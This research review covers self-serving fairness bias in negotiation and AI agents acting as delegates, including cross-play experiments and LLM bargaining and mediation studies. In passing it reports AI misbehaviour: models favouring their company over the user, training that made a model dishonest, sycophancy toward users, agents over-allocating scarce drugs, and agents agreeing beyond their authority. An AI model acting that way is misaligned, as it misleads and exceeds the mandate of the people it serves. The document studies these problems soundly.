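There is much less evidence on whether delegates favour the companies behind them. Stocker and Lehr (2025), in *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI*, call developers, platforms and advertisers "shadow principals", because an agent may serve their aims as well as the user's. Stanford HAI (2026) warns that no rules require companies to disclose such conflicts of interest. Groundwork Collaborative's op-ed *How Do We Stop AI Agents From Becoming the Most Sophisticated Snake Oil Salesmen Yet?* quotes a study of models with advertising incentives, which found that all of them sometimes favoured the company over the user. This finding is some reason to suspect bias towards the company, but it does not measure what the models judged to be fair.

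Users can't count on their contracts for protection. Greenwood (2026) writes in *Loyal Agent Evals* that commercial AI providers generally don't accept an agent's legal duties in their consumer terms. The Stanford Loyal Agents Initiative's *Observable Contractual Loyalty* (2026) found no provider in its survey that expressly accepted a duty of loyalty.

No published test appears to have measured whether an AI agent's fairness judgments depend on how the agent itself is scored. But scoring could explain why models side with users. In the experiments on personal conflicts, people rated supportive replies 9% to 15% higher in quality than critical ones, and were more willing to use the model again. A developer that trains a model on users' ratings may teach it to take their side, and gain customers by doing so. Testing the model with each party as the user would reveal this bias, but not that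 it came from the ratings or that the company also benefits.

Li and Shi report that Anthropic found that training Claude Opus 4.7 in business skills and in resisting hostile agents had contributed to dishonesty. Anthropic dropped that training for Opus 4.8, which was more honest but easier to scam and worse at negotiating.

### Loyalty and a fair settlement

Under American agency law, as Liu summarises it, an agent must act loyally for the principal's benefit, stay within its authority, keep confidences, and be candid and diligent. Loyalty is easy to justify when the other side also has an advocate. Suppose two agents settle halfway between their opening claims. If Nora's agent opens at an impartial 300 euros and the shop's agent opens at 150, she gets 225. If her agent opens at 450 instead, she gets 300. An agent that negotiates impartially against an opponent that doesn't can cost its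 principal money without making the result fairer.

But an agent that knows only Nora's case will also serve her badly. Suppose the shop sincerely thinks 240 euros is fair and will go no higher than 280. An agent that can't see how anyone could honestly think 240 is fair may mistake an offer of 260 for a trick and hold out for 400. An agent that understands the shop's reasons could look for a refund the shop can justify to itself, which would also make the shop less likely to delay the payment or reopen the dispute.

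An agent can mostly meet these demands if it keeps advocacy separate from judgment. It can tell Nora that it will argue for 450, that a neutral person would probably say 300, and that the shop seems to believe 240 is fair. The duty of candour arguably requires the agent to tell her this, since she has to decide which offer to accept.

Loyalty and honesty conflict if the shop's agent asks Nora's agent what it honestly thinks is fair. Nora's agent could decline to answer, but it would be lying if it said 450. Huang and colleagues hold that loyalty doesn't excuse untruthfulness, although they consider it unsettled where strategic ambiguity becomes deception. Their results suggest that agents can learn to withhold information without lying. Training reduced the share of private information that a counterpart could recover from three small models to between 6% and 19%, while false or misleading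 statements stayed at or below 3.1% of sampled replies. Anthropic's experience is less encouraging, but it concerned business success, and pursuing that may make it harder to stay honest than keeping a secret does.

Loyalty and fairness also seem to conflict if the shop offers 400 euros and Nora's agent thinks 300 is fair. Microsoft acknowledges that compromise is sometimes the right outcome, because pushing too hard can damage a relationship the principal values. But that reason is still based on the principal's interests, and it is weak if Nora will never visit the shop again. The loyal choice then depends on what she asked for. If she wants as much money as possible, the agent should take the 400. If she wants only a fair refund, it has to tell her that the offer is too high, which it can do only if its judgment hasn't shifted towards her side.

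## Experiments that pair agents with different fairness rules

Two unbiased delegates can reach an impasse because they follow different impartial fairness rules. Earlier research on learning agents had mostly used games with one obvious way to cooperate, where this problem can't arise. Stastny and colleagues designed games with several ways to cooperate, trained agents to follow different fairness rules, and measured how well agents with different rules cooperated.

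### Impartial rules that select different outcomes

In the simplest of these games, two players choose B or S at the same time, over and over. The table lists Player 1's payoff first, then Player 2's.

| | Player 2 chooses B | Player 2 chooses S |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 chooses B | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Player 1 chooses S | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

Both players want to match, and neither can gain by cheating. They only have to settle on B or S.

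A welfare function scores an outcome by how good it is for the players taken together, so it can serve as a fairness rule. With these payoffs, the utilitarian function (the sum) selects B, the egalitarian function (the lower payoff) selects S, and the Nash function (the product of the gains) selects a fair coin toss between them. *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (2022) also describes the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule, which gives both players the same fraction of the most they could gain. It too selects the coin toss, which pays 3 and 1.5 on average, 75% of the most each player could get.

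The utilitarian and egalitarian rules work only if the players' payoffs are comparable. Doubling all of Player 2's payoffs would not change Player 2's preferences, but the two agreements would then give (4, 2) and (2, 4), and both rules would rank B and S equally. The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky rules would still select the coin toss. Payoffs in euros are easy to compare, but two companies' estimates of what a contract is worth to them may not be.

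Rules conflict in this way only when the players' positions are unequal. If the agreements paid (3, 2) and (2, 3), a fair coin toss between them would satisfy every impartial rule.

### Training agents apart and then pairing them

Stastny and colleagues trained their agents by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from the rewards its actions bring. They compared how agents did with the partner they had trained with (self-play) and with an agent from a separate training run (cross-play). Cross-play resembles a situation where two companies each train a negotiating system in private and then let the systems negotiate with each other.

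Some agents followed the utilitarian rule, and others followed an "inequity-averse" rule, which adds the payoffs and subtracts a penalty for the difference between them. If the penalty is β times the difference, one round of B scores 5 − 3β and one round of S scores 4, so the rule selects S when β is above one third.

It would have been unfair to judge these agents by only one of their rules. The researchers therefore calculated, for each rule, how far a pair had got from complete failure towards the best possible outcome, and kept the highest result:

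score = the maximum over rules *w* of [*w*(outcome) − *w*(failure)] / [*w*(best) − *w*(failure)].

A pair that always plays S gets 0.8 under the utilitarian rule but 1 under the inequity-averse rule, so its score is 1. A pair that matches on B in half the rounds and fails to match in the other half scores 0.5.

In games with a single cooperative outcome, such as the repeated prisoner's dilemma, agents from separate training runs usually cooperated. In the unequal games, scores fell slightly when separately trained agents followed the same fairness rule and steeply when they followed different ones.

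None of these agents was biased, since each would have applied the same formula in the other role. They also lacked the aversion to unfair deals that, in the linear model, leaves no agreement both sides would accept. When a utilitarian agent kept choosing B, it was following one good agreement while its partner followed another, so both got nothing.

Developers can cause this failure without choosing a fairness rule. Stastny and colleagues also trained agents with LOLA, a method in which each agent takes into account how its actions will change what its partner learns. LOLA specifies no welfare function, yet some training runs settled on B and others on S, and agents from different runs failed to match.

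The experiments left out some difficulties of real negotiation. The agents knew each other's payoffs, which real negotiators usually conceal. The researchers also discarded agents that were trained on the utilitarian rule but learned to play S instead, so the results cover only agents that had learned their rules properly.

### Punishing a partner for following another rule

The agents with explicit rules used a form of tit-for-tat. Each had learned how both players should act under its rule and how to minimize its partner's reward. During play, it tracked how much its partner gained by departing from the expected actions. If the gain became large enough, the agent punished its partner for a while and then went back to cooperating.

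In the game with B and S, a partner that follows another rule gains nothing from doing so, so the agents never punished each other but repeatedly failed to coordinate. In a more complicated game, they did punish each other. A red and a blue agent moved around a grid on which two coins appeared at a time. One was a cooperation coin, which they could collect only by stepping on it together. The other was a disagreement coin, which only the agent of that coin's colour could collect.

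The agents earned the most in total if they always went for the cooperation coin, but one of them benefited from it more than the other. Under the inequity-averse rule, the agent that benefited less could sometimes take its own disagreement coin to make up the difference. A utilitarian partner saw this as cheating, because the agent had profited by abandoning the joint task. The utilitarian agent then punished its partner even though the partner was following an impartial rule of its own, much as people retaliate when they mistake a different view of fairness for bad faith.

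### Checking for a different rule first

Stastny and colleagues then built "norm-adaptive" agents, which can follow different rules in different circumstances. Each has a list of rules it accepts and proceeds as follows:

1. It starts with one rule from the list, chosen at random or by preference.
2. It checks whether its partner is merely following a different rule. If so, it doesn't punish, but draws a rule from its list again.
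3. If its partner is defecting, it punishes as before.

The order matters because the old agent had only the last of these tests, and so treated some honest disagreement as defection.

The table gives the scores for separately trained agents in the coin game.

| | Second agent accepts only utilitarian | Second agent accepts only inequity-averse | Second agent accepts both |
|---|---|---|---|
| First agent accepts only utilitarian | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
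| First agent accepts only inequity-averse | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| First agent accepts both | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

The worst pairing, at 0.12, improves to 0.69 when only the second agent becomes flexible and to 0.91 when only the first does. In the game with B and S, the agents failed to coordinate only when the two lists had no rule in common.

The same pair of rules also scores 0.92 when the agents hold them the other way round. This is probably because of who benefits from which rule. If the agent that gains less from the cooperation coin is inequity-averse, it takes extra coins that its utilitarian partner doesn't allow. If that agent is utilitarian, it never takes the extra coins that its inequity-averse partner would allow. The agents then still disagree about what is fair, but neither takes more than the other allows.

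If this explanation is right, disagreement over rules does the most damage when each side holds the rule that favours it, as self-serving judgment tends to make them do. In the game with B and S, however, two agents that each try to follow the rule that favours the other fail to coordinate just as surely as two selfish ones.

### The price of flexibility

A rigid agent can steer a flexible one. If one agent accepts both rules and its partner accepts only the inequity-averse rule, both will end up following the inequity-averse rule.

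We can calculate how much this lowers payoffs in the game with B and S. Suppose the agents play 20 rounds, and Player 1 prefers the utilitarian rule while Player 2 prefers the egalitarian one, so they miss in the first round. After every miss, a flexible agent picks one of the two rules at random, and a rigid agent keeps its own. If at least one agent is flexible, they have an even chance of matching in the round after each miss, so they miss about two rounds on average. The table gives their average payoffs per round.

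| | Player 2 is flexible | Player 2 is rigid |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 is flexible | 2.7, 1.35 | 1.8, 1.8 |
| Player 1 is rigid | 3.6, 0.9 | 0, 0 |

Each agent does best by being rigid if the other is flexible, and flexible if the other is rigid. Principals deciding how flexible to make their agents therefore face a new bargaining problem, in which both may make their agents rigid and get nothing.

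Stastny and colleagues show that a better design can't remove this trade-off entirely. Suppose each rule's agreement is an equilibrium, meaning that neither player could gain by being the only one to depart from it. If two agents then stick to different rules, neither can get more than it would under the rule it likes less. Here, that limits Player 1 to 2 and Player 2 to 1. Two flexible agents get more, 2.7 and 1.35, but either could then gain by becoming rigid.

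To allow some flexibility without rewarding inflated claims, Yudkowsky's older proposal in *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* suggests accepting a deal you consider unfair only if the other side also does worse than under the deal you consider fair. Suppose both sides get 8 without a deal, and you think (12, 12) is fair while your partner thinks (11, 13) is. If you accept (11, 13), others will have a reason to exaggerate what they consider fair. But you can safely accept (10, 11), because your partner would have got 12 by agreeing with you.

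One commenter proposed giving each side what the other thinks it deserves, which is (11, 12) in this example. That wastes less, but your partner gets 12 however large its own claim, so it can exaggerate and reduce your share without losing anything itself. Under Yudkowsky's version, the further a deal is from what you consider fair, the less your partner gets, so exaggerating lowers its own payoff. *Cooperative Oracles* (2017) generalises the idea to games in which each player has its own set of outcomes it considers fair.

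If Dora and Felix used the commenter's version, she would get the 6,000 euros he thinks she deserves, and he would get the 3,000 she thinks he deserves. Neither could keep the remaining 3,000, which might go to charity. This compromise is expensive, but they lost 10,000 by missing the deadline. It would suit partners who refuse unfair deals to avoid being exploited, but it would not help those who refuse because unfair deals feel bad, since Dora would still get 3,000 euros less than she thinks is fair.

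*Safe Pareto Improvements* (2024) relies on renegotiation instead. If two programs make incompatible demands, they can switch to a better outcome that both committed in advance to accept. The paper proves that this can guarantee each player at least the lowest payoff it gets in any efficient outcome, meaning one where no other outcome is better for both players. The players needn't agree beforehand on a particular compromise. In the game with B and S, the guarantee is 2 for Player 1 and 1 for Player 2, the same as the ceiling above. It wouldn't help Dora and Felix, because an efficient division could leave either of them with no more than the cancellation fee. The guarantee matters more when a breakdown is worse than giving in completely.

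Such commitments work only if each side can verify the other's. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining*, a summary of this research, notes that advanced AI systems might do this by inspecting each other's code, but warns that the same transparency could make aggressive commitments more credible and therefore more tempting.

### Language models with ethical frameworks

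Stastny and colleagues suggested that future agents might resolve their disagreements by discussing which principles to use. Language models can hold such a discussion, but it is harder to establish whether doing so helps.

The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes an early experiment in which Akata and colleagues had GPT-4 play a repeated game where two players want to match but prefer different options. People usually take turns in this game, but GPT-4 chose its own preferred option in every round. Taking turns would have satisfied any impartial rule, so this was not a clash of fairness rules. GPT-4 is now several generations old, and prompting it to think about the other player's move first significantly improved its coordination.

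*Beyond Arrow's Impossibility* (Chaki, Gourru and Velcin, 2026) gave language models explicit ethical frameworks. In each debate, two agents discussed how to divide scarce hospital resources, such as intensive care beds, ventilators, drugs and nursing hours, among eight patients. One agent could draw on passages from a philosophical text, for example Mill's *Utilitarianism* or Rawls's *A Theory of Justice*. The other had either no framework or instructions to discriminate by race, age, sex and wealth. After three rounds, each agent submitted its own final allocation. The study ran 600 debates using Llama 3.3 and Qwen 2.5.

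The frameworks changed the allocations, but not always in the intended direction. The table gives two scores for the agent with a framework when its partner had none. The first multiplies each patient's chance of survival by the share of that patient's needs that the allocation met, then adds up the results. A utilitarian should maximise this score. The second is the share of needs met for the worst-off patient, which a follower of Rawls should maximise.

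| Framework | Survival score | Needs met for the worst-off patient |
|---|---|---|
| Prioritarian (extra weight on the disadvantaged) | 5.54 | 74% |
| Care ethics | 5.40 | 70% |
| Utilitarian | 5.17 | 50% |
| Egalitarian | 5.11 | 67% |
| Rawlsian | 4.94 | 67% |

The prioritarian agents beat the utilitarian ones on the utilitarian score and the Rawlsian ones on the Rawlsian score. This may be partly because the study counted any amount of a resource, even a single nursing hour, as meeting the need for it. But an agent that has read Rawls doesn't maximise Rawls's criterion as reliably as Stastny's agents maximised theirs. An experimenter who pairs a "utilitarian" language model with a "Rawlsian" one therefore has to check that they actually follow different rules.

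Large disagreements also remained after the debates. Against a discriminating partner, the Rawlsian agent's final allocation met 59% of the worst-off patient's needs on average, and its partner's met 6%. Chaki and colleagues argue that fairness emerges from the exchange because the agents correct each other's omissions. But since each agent submitted its own allocation, and neither lost anything if the two differed, the study can't show whether the disagreement would have caused an impasse. The study also never paired two agents with different frameworks.

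In one debate, two agents avoided a conflict by promising patients more of a drug than the hospital had. By the second round they had agreed on the beds, the ventilator and the operations. They then kept raising the amounts of the drug for various patients without cutting anyone else's, until their final allocations required 50 and 53 units, though the hospital had only 45.

No published experiment appears to have given two language model agents different fairness rules and left both worse off if they failed to agree, as Stastny and colleagues did with simpler agents.

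### When agreement comes easily

Language models rarely fail to reach a deal in ordinary bargaining. In *From Chats to Markets*, Liu, Gu and colleagues (2026) tested five models on 160 tasks such as renting a flat or ordering a meal. The agents negotiated the price and other terms, such as the length of a lease. They had up to 20 rounds but typically finished in three to seven, and they ran out of time in 0.6% to 8.2% of tasks, depending on the model.

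On average, the deals achieved only 57% to 67% of the greatest possible joint gain, because the agents overlooked trades that would have helped both sides. For every model, at most 8.9% of agreements were both fair and efficient by the benchmark's standard.

To meet that standard, an agreement had to come within about 5% of the greatest joint gain, and the product of the two sides' shares of that gain had to be at least 0.20. Any split between 28–72 and 72–28 passes if the two sides capture the whole gain, so the fairness requirement is lenient. But an equal split fails if it wastes much of the gain. If each side gets 31% of the greatest joint gain, for example, the product is only about 0.10.

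Much of the shortfall comes from waste rather than unfairness. Only 21.2% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's agreements and 14.5% of GPT-5.4's were efficient. Of those efficient agreements, about 40% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's and 56% of GPT-5.4's were also fair. The result doesn't measure how often the agents made an unequal split of whatever gain they achieved.

The low failure rates are also weak evidence about what happens when fairness rules clash, because Liu and colleagues normally had the same model play both sides and gave neither side a fairness rule to defend. Their tests were thus closer to self-play than to cross-play, and Stastny's agents also did well in self-play.

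Ríos, Manrique and colleagues (2025) paired different models in *The Illusion of Rationality*. In one game, a seller with a cost of 40 negotiated with a buyer who valued the item at 60. If the models had shared a rule such as splitting the gain equally, both sides would have earned about 10, whichever models were playing. Instead, Gemini 2.5 Pro tended to earn more than its opponents in both roles, while GPT-4.1 mini earned little as a seller. When copies of the same model bargained, the seller's opening price strongly predicted the final price, with a correlation of 0.78 for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and 0.91 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These agents seem to have agreed because one gave way to the other's price, much as a flexible agent gives way to a rigid one.

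People are less accommodating than language models. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), 216 people traded coloured chips in groups of three, and groups of language model agents played the same games. The models made generous offers that the others usually accepted. People's offers were closer to ordinary norms of fairness, but other people refused them more often. In the game with three colours, people still achieved 59% of the greatest possible joint gain, compared with 62% for GPT-4o. The other model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, achieved less than GPT-4o overall. Both models date from 2024, but the comparison suggests that groups can refuse many offers without losing much, provided they can keep trading.

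Training can make agents agree even more readily. In *Learning to Negotiate* (Anantaprayoon, Babina and colleagues, 2026), two copies of a small model took opposing positions on a dilemma and were told to take each other's aims into account. If they failed to agree within seven turns, the copy in training got no reward. Training raised the agreement rate from about 91% to 97% and cut the average time to agreement from 2.3 rounds to 1.9. Anantaprayoon and colleagues acknowledge that faster agreement may just mean premature compromise.

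One of their examples shows how this can happen. A therapist's client has confessed to a serious crime for which someone else is in prison. One agent had to defend confidentiality and the other justice for the prisoner. They agreed that the therapist should encourage the client to confess voluntarily, which would satisfy both principles. But they did not settle which principle the therapist should follow if the client refuses. A second model, which judged whether the agents had agreed, had instructions to overlook unresolved minor details.

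Agents that agree readily can avoid an impasse when nobody is committed to a particular rule. Many agents seem to share a default of splitting equally. Yao and colleagues found that all three models they tested made equal splits even when these were wasteful, Claude 4.5 Sonnet most often. If Dora and Felix only want to get paid before the deadline, two agents that quickly settle on equal shares will serve them well enough.

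But if Dora would really reject anything below 8,000 euros and Felix anything below 5,000, no division of the 12,000 satisfies both. Their agents might still agree within two rounds to give Dora 7,500 and Felix 4,500. A benchmark would count this as a success, although both agents had exceeded their authority and the impasse would return when the partners had to sign. A high agreement rate is a good sign only if the agents also fail to agree when no acceptable deal exists. Experiments would therefore have to include such cases and count every agreement in them as an error.

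## Ways to reduce the bias or get past it

The shares that Dora and Felix consider fair for themselves add up to 3,000 euros more than the profit. If bias caused the whole gap, correcting both judgments would close it. But if Dora and Felix impartially hold different ideals, they need a procedure for choosing a division that both can accept. Most remedies either reduce bias or provide such a procedure, but not both.

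### Listing the weaknesses in one's own case

In *Creating Convergence*, Babcock and colleagues tried to remove the bias from the motorcycle case. They had 49 pairs of MBA students bargain for points towards a course grade. After reading the file, both students in 23 of the pairs learned that disputants often overlook the weaknesses in their own case, so judges' awards tend to be lower than plaintiffs expect and higher than defendants expect. They then listed the weaknesses in their own case, without showing them to the other side. The other 26 pairs skipped this exercise.

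One of the 23 pairs that listed weaknesses failed to settle (4%), compared with nine of the other 26 (35%). With so few pairs, the true reduction could plausibly be from about 10 to 50 percentage points.

The exercise also cut the average gap between the plaintiff's and the defendant's predictions of the judge's award from $21,783 to $4,676. Many pairs still disagreed, but in about half of those pairs the defendant now expected the larger award, which makes it easy to settle. By Shavell's condition, a pair with the average gap could have settled for financial reasons alone up to the third exchange of bids without the exercise, and up to the fifth with it. The closer predictions might therefore explain the extra settlements, even if nobody's view of fairness changed.

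Babcock and colleagues also asked what settlement was fair, but reported only how the exercise affected predictions. Stark and Milyavsky reported its effect on both predictions and fairness judgments. About half of their law students listed weaknesses, and the table compares those students' answers with the others'. The 2019 amounts are 50% higher, to allow for inflation.

| | Without the exercise | After listing weaknesses |
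|---|---|---|
| Pairs that failed to settle, 1997 | 35% | 4% |
| Average exchanges of bids before settling, 1997 | 4.1 | 2.4 |
| Average combined legal fees, 1997 | $27,308 | $13,478 |
| Gap in predicted awards, 1997 | $21,783 | $4,676 |
| Gap in predicted awards, 2019 | $8,172 | −$3,065 |
| Gap in fair settlements, 2019 | $16,351 | $15,684 |

In 2019, the exercise eliminated the gap in predictions but hardly changed the gap in fairness judgments. The instruction may be partly responsible. People who read it learn that awards tend to disappoint them, which is a reason to adjust their forecast but not their view of what is fair. People can also admit a weakness in their case without thinking they deserve less. One student on the plaintiff's side noted that he had not seen a doctor until months after the accident. A judge might hold that against him, but he could still believe he deserves full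 compensation.

The exercise is therefore more promising for lawsuits than for Dora and Felix, who have no court ruling to predict.

### Why warnings fail

Simply telling disputants about the bias changed neither its size nor the settlement rate in earlier research that Babcock and colleagues describe. People who were warned expected their opponent to be biased but seemed to think they were immune, which is an example of the bias blind spot. A warning could even do harm if it gives Dora another reason to dismiss what Felix says.

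According to Stark and Milyavsky, the 1997 instruction to list weaknesses began with a warning that plaintiffs' figures were typically $20,000 higher than defendants'. Warnings alone had failed, so the effect probably came from the list, but the experiment did not test the list on its own.

Loewenstein told Scientific American that having people write an essay about the other side's point of view also failed. According to the same interview, he found that listing the weaknesses in one's own case helped only "a bit", less than the 1997 figures suggest. The essay may fail because Felix can write a good argument for proportional shares as an exercise, without accepting it as a reason to take less. Listing weaknesses makes him look for faults in his own argument. Thinking about opponents can also remind people how selfish they expect those opponents to be, as in Epley's fishing experiment.

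Asking people to be neutral is no more reliable. Spamann (2020) tested this in *Lawyers' Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention* on law students who had just argued one side of *U.S. v. Newman* in class. In two semesters, a random half of the students read a reminder to stop thinking as advocates and answer as neutral observers. The two sides' predictions of who would win differed by 26 percentage points among students who read the reminder, and by 31 points among those who had learned their roles in class and did not read it. The first figure has a margin of error of 26 points, so the study may have missed a moderate benefit.

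The reminder affected the students' answers. In those two semesters, 42% of the students who read it predicted a win for the petitioner, compared with 24% of the others. The reminded students' predictions were closer to even, but the two sides remained far apart.

Spamann cites a more elaborate method that did eliminate the bias. Schweizer asked people to estimate separately each probability needed for a calculation, then showed them what their estimates implied together. But the method works only for questions that probability theory can answer, and Felix can't calculate how much weight to give to hours.

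### Experienced negotiators

Babcock and colleagues doubt that experience reduces the bias, because negotiators would have to learn from their mistakes. To do so, a lawyer would have to lose repeatedly in court, blame the losses on their own poor judgment rather than on unfair judges, and then manage to correct that judgment.

Evidence from civil trials suggests that experience does not make lawyers' forecasts more accurate. Stark and Milyavsky cite a study by Kiser and others of 2,000 civil trials in California, in which 61% of plaintiffs and 24% of defendants had rejected an offer that was better than their result at trial. Some of these parties may have made a sound decision and been unlucky. But if experience had improved lawyers' forecasts, those with more years of practice should have had lower error rates, and they did not.

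Practising lawyers may also benefit less from listing weaknesses. Goodman-Delahunty and others tried a similar exercise with lawyers in real cases but could not reproduce its effect. They suggested that people with more invested in the outcome are harder to debias. Jeklic (2023), in *Can you trust your lawyer's call?*, likewise found that legal advisers' predictions of a judge's award favoured their own side and that this bias was resistant to debiasing. Stark and Milyavsky did not study bargaining, so the evidence for the fall in impasse from 35% to 4% still comes mainly from the original 49 pairs.

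### Judging before taking a side

Asking people for a judgment before they have a side may be a more reliable way to get an unbiased one. The role-timing test supports this, although timing had a much smaller effect on settlement in a replication. This usually can't be done in a lawsuit, because people in a collision know at once who hit whom. But partners can do it when they start a project. Dora and Felix could have agreed on a rule before they knew who would work more.

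People might still disagree about which rule is fair even when they don't know which side they will be on. *From ideals to deals* (Halko and Miettinen, 2016) describes an experiment by Becker and Miller in which people divided money before they knew who would start with more. Some ignored the difference in starting amounts, some compensated for it fully, and others chose something in between.

### Experience as a neutral judge

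People might also bargain more fairly if they have judged similar disputes from a neutral position. Halko and Miettinen tested this with 194 participants in Finland. A "rich" negotiator started with 6 euros and a "poor" one with nothing, and they had to divide another 12 euros. They made simultaneous demands and received what they asked for if the total was no more than 12. Otherwise both got nothing, and the rich negotiator also lost the initial 6 euros. Both also chose how they would divide the 12 euros if they could decide alone, and two arbitrators with nothing at stake proposed divisions. A random draw determined whose choices counted.

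Participants alternated between negotiating and arbitrating for three rounds. The table compares negotiators in the first round with those in the second, who had just been arbitrators.

| Average amount out of 12 euros | Without arbitration experience | After arbitrating |
|---|---|---|
| Poor negotiator's demand | 6.07 | 6.31 |
| Rich negotiator's demand | 5.40 | 4.72 |
| Share the poor negotiator would take if free to decide | 7.43 | 8.26 |
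| Share the rich negotiator would take if free to decide | 6.87 | 6.77 |

Negotiators who had first served as arbitrators demanded less when they were rich, but not when they were poor. The two negotiators' demands added up to an average of 11.47 euros without this experience and 11.03 euros with it, so there was slightly more room for agreement. But the rich negotiators may have demanded less out of caution, because after seeing the case for helping the poor negotiator, they may have expected the poor negotiator to demand more.

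When negotiators could decide alone, those with arbitration experience chose divisions further from the arbitrators' average of 6.94 euros for the poor negotiator. Halko and Miettinen conclude that the experience made these choices more biased. However, the arbitrators' answers clustered around 6 euros, which divides the 12 euros equally, and 9 euros, which makes the final totals equal. A negotiator who switches from 6 to 9 moves further from the average, even though both choices follow an impartial ideal.

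The experiment suggests that someone who has been a party to a dispute can later judge fairly between others. When they arbitrated, former rich negotiators gave poor negotiators 7.11 euros on average and former poor negotiators gave them 6.75, so neither group favoured its old side. Nobody played both the rich and the poor negotiator, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when people experience both sides of a dispute.

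### Mediators and arbitrators

A mediator helps the parties reach an agreement, while an arbitrator decides for them. Loewenstein recommends arbitration because it can make use of the bias. As Scientific American explains, people who are convinced that their claim is fair expect a neutral person to agree with them, so both sides may willingly let an arbitrator decide.

Suppose an arbitrator would charge Dora and Felix 500 euros each. Dora expects an award of 9,000, which would leave her 8,500 after the fee, and Felix expects 6,000, which would leave him 5,500. Both amounts are above the partners' stated minimums of 8,000 and 5,000, so both agree to arbitration. If the arbitrator then awards Dora 7,500 and Felix 4,500, they end up with 7,000 and 4,000. Neither would have accepted that as an offer, so arbitration works only if they commit beforehand to accept the result.

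The same optimism can discourage people from settling before the arbitrator decides. Babcock and colleagues cite evaluations by MacCoun and others of a New Jersey programme that required arbitration in car accident cases. Most of the cases that went to arbitration would otherwise have settled, and the programme had no appreciable effect on settlement rates or litigation costs.

Mediators can try to correct the bias itself. Babcock and her co-authors complain that mediators often urge the parties to settle but don't change how they see the case. They propose that courts and mediators have each side list the weaknesses in its own case, which costs little and needs no new stage in the proceedings.

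Arbitration can also resolve an impartial disagreement, because the parties don't have to share a principle. But the result depends on the arbitrator's principle. In the Finnish experiment, a poor negotiator might have received 6 euros from one arbitrator and 9 from another. Dora and Felix might therefore argue over whom to appoint. They could draw a name at random from a panel of people with different views. Both might accept that procedure as fair even if they would disagree about the award.

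### When only one side gives up its bias

A party that corrects its own judgment may lose money to one that doesn't. Suppose neutral judges would give Dora 7,500 euros and Felix 4,500. In the linear model of aversion to unfair deals, Dora's minimum of 8,000 euros falls to about 6,690 if she comes to see 7,500 as her fair share. Felix still insists on 5,000, so the most she can get is 7,000. If they settle in the middle of this range, she gets about 6,840, which is 660 less than the neutral judges would give her. If Felix corrects his judgment too, his minimum falls to 3,800, and the middle of the range gives her about 7,440.

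Dora still does far better with 6,840 euros than with the 1,000-euro cancellation fee. Her concession is harder to justify if the two parties would have reached a deal anyway. If both had a weaker aversion to unfairness, with a *b* of 2, they could agree despite their biases, and the middle of the range would give her 7,000 euros. Correcting only her judgment would lower this to 6,500 and gain her nothing.

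More accurate forecasts are less risky for the party that makes them. A plaintiff who stops overestimating the judge's award will turn down fewer offers that are better than going to trial, whatever the defendant believes.

In the weakness-listing experiment, either both members of a pair did the exercise or neither did, so the results don't show the effect of debiasing only one side. A court could require both sides to list weaknesses, but it can't easily check how seriously each side takes the task if the lists stay private. Seven of Stark and Milyavsky's participants listed no weaknesses.

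### Consulting a blinded copy

People who know which side they are on can't set that knowledge aside completely, and neither can language models. But a model's developer can run a second copy that wasn't given that information. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* tested this method, called self-blinding, on GPT-4.1 and the small open model Qwen2.5-7B.

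The models judged 60 disputes over issues such as housework, loans and inheritance. Every prompt contained both parties' accounts and labelled one as the user's, and the model had to side with one of them. Each party was the user once, so a model that judged only the content would have supported the same party both times. Both models tended to favour whichever party was the user.

Instructions did not make GPT-4.1 impartial. When the researchers told it to ignore which side was the user's, or to answer as if it didn't know, it still favoured the user on average. When they told it not to be sycophantic, it favoured the other party instead.

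To test self-blinding, the researchers replaced "my side" and "their side" with labels such as "Person D" and "Person Q" and gave the dispute to a fresh copy of the model. They then gave the copy's answer to the original model, which still had information identifying the user. GPT-4.1 followed the copy's answer 79% of the time and Qwen 85%. Both models favoured the user much less than they had under instructions alone, but some bias remained. GPT-4.1 followed the copy 83% of the time when its answer favoured the user and 76% when it didn't.

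The study interprets this difference as a sign that the models sometimes knowingly favoured the user. It may instead show only that the user's identity affected how much weight the models gave the copy's answer. Either way, a developer could avoid the problem by giving the user the copy's answer directly.

The copy has to start a new conversation. In a related test on decisions such as loan applications, the researchers gave the models a version of the case without the person's race and gender and told them to consider only that version, but left the original in the conversation. With that instruction, the models' answers were further from those of a copy that had never seen the person's race and gender than they were without it.

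In the disputes, the models also rarely consulted a copy unprompted, and when they did, they often left out information it needed. Developers would therefore do better to build the consultation into the software than to leave it to the agent.

This method could give Nora, whose bicycle frame cracked, a neutral estimate of a fair refund. Her agent's software would send her account and the shop's to a fresh copy of itself without saying which party it represented. The agent could tell Nora the copy's estimate and still argue for more in the talks. But if the software has only Nora's account of how the frame cracked, removing her name won't supply the shop's side.

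Other remedies transfer less well to AI agents. Agents can easily list the weaknesses in their principal's case, but the results with law students suggest this might correct their forecasts without changing what they call fair. Experience in both roles won't help an agent that starts each negotiation with no memory of the last, unless its developer trains it on that experience. The developer can instead run a role-reversal test on the current case.

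Blinded copies of two different models may still hold different fairness ideals. The agents then need either a procedure, such as referring the dispute to an arbitrator both principals accept, or policies that can adapt to different fairness norms.

### Language models as mediators

Language models can also act as the neutral third party. In *Simulating Dispute Mediation with LLM-Based Agents for Legal Research*, a model mediated simulated versions of 330 real civil disputes from China. It heard both sides, received the established facts, proposed a solution and discussed it with the parties. A mediation counted as a success only if every party accepted the final solution.

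Legal experts compared simulated and human mediations of 20 disputes. They preferred the simulated mediator's preliminary solution in 50% of cases and the human's in 10%. They preferred the human's awareness of fairness in 25% of cases and the simulation's in 10%, and saw no difference in the rest. With only 20 disputes, the difference on fairness is three cases.

The parties were language models too, so a high success rate would not show that people would accept the same proposals. The study also reports signs of surface-level consensus, where people go along with a solution without being convinced by it. Such an agreement may still be worth having if the parties keep to it.

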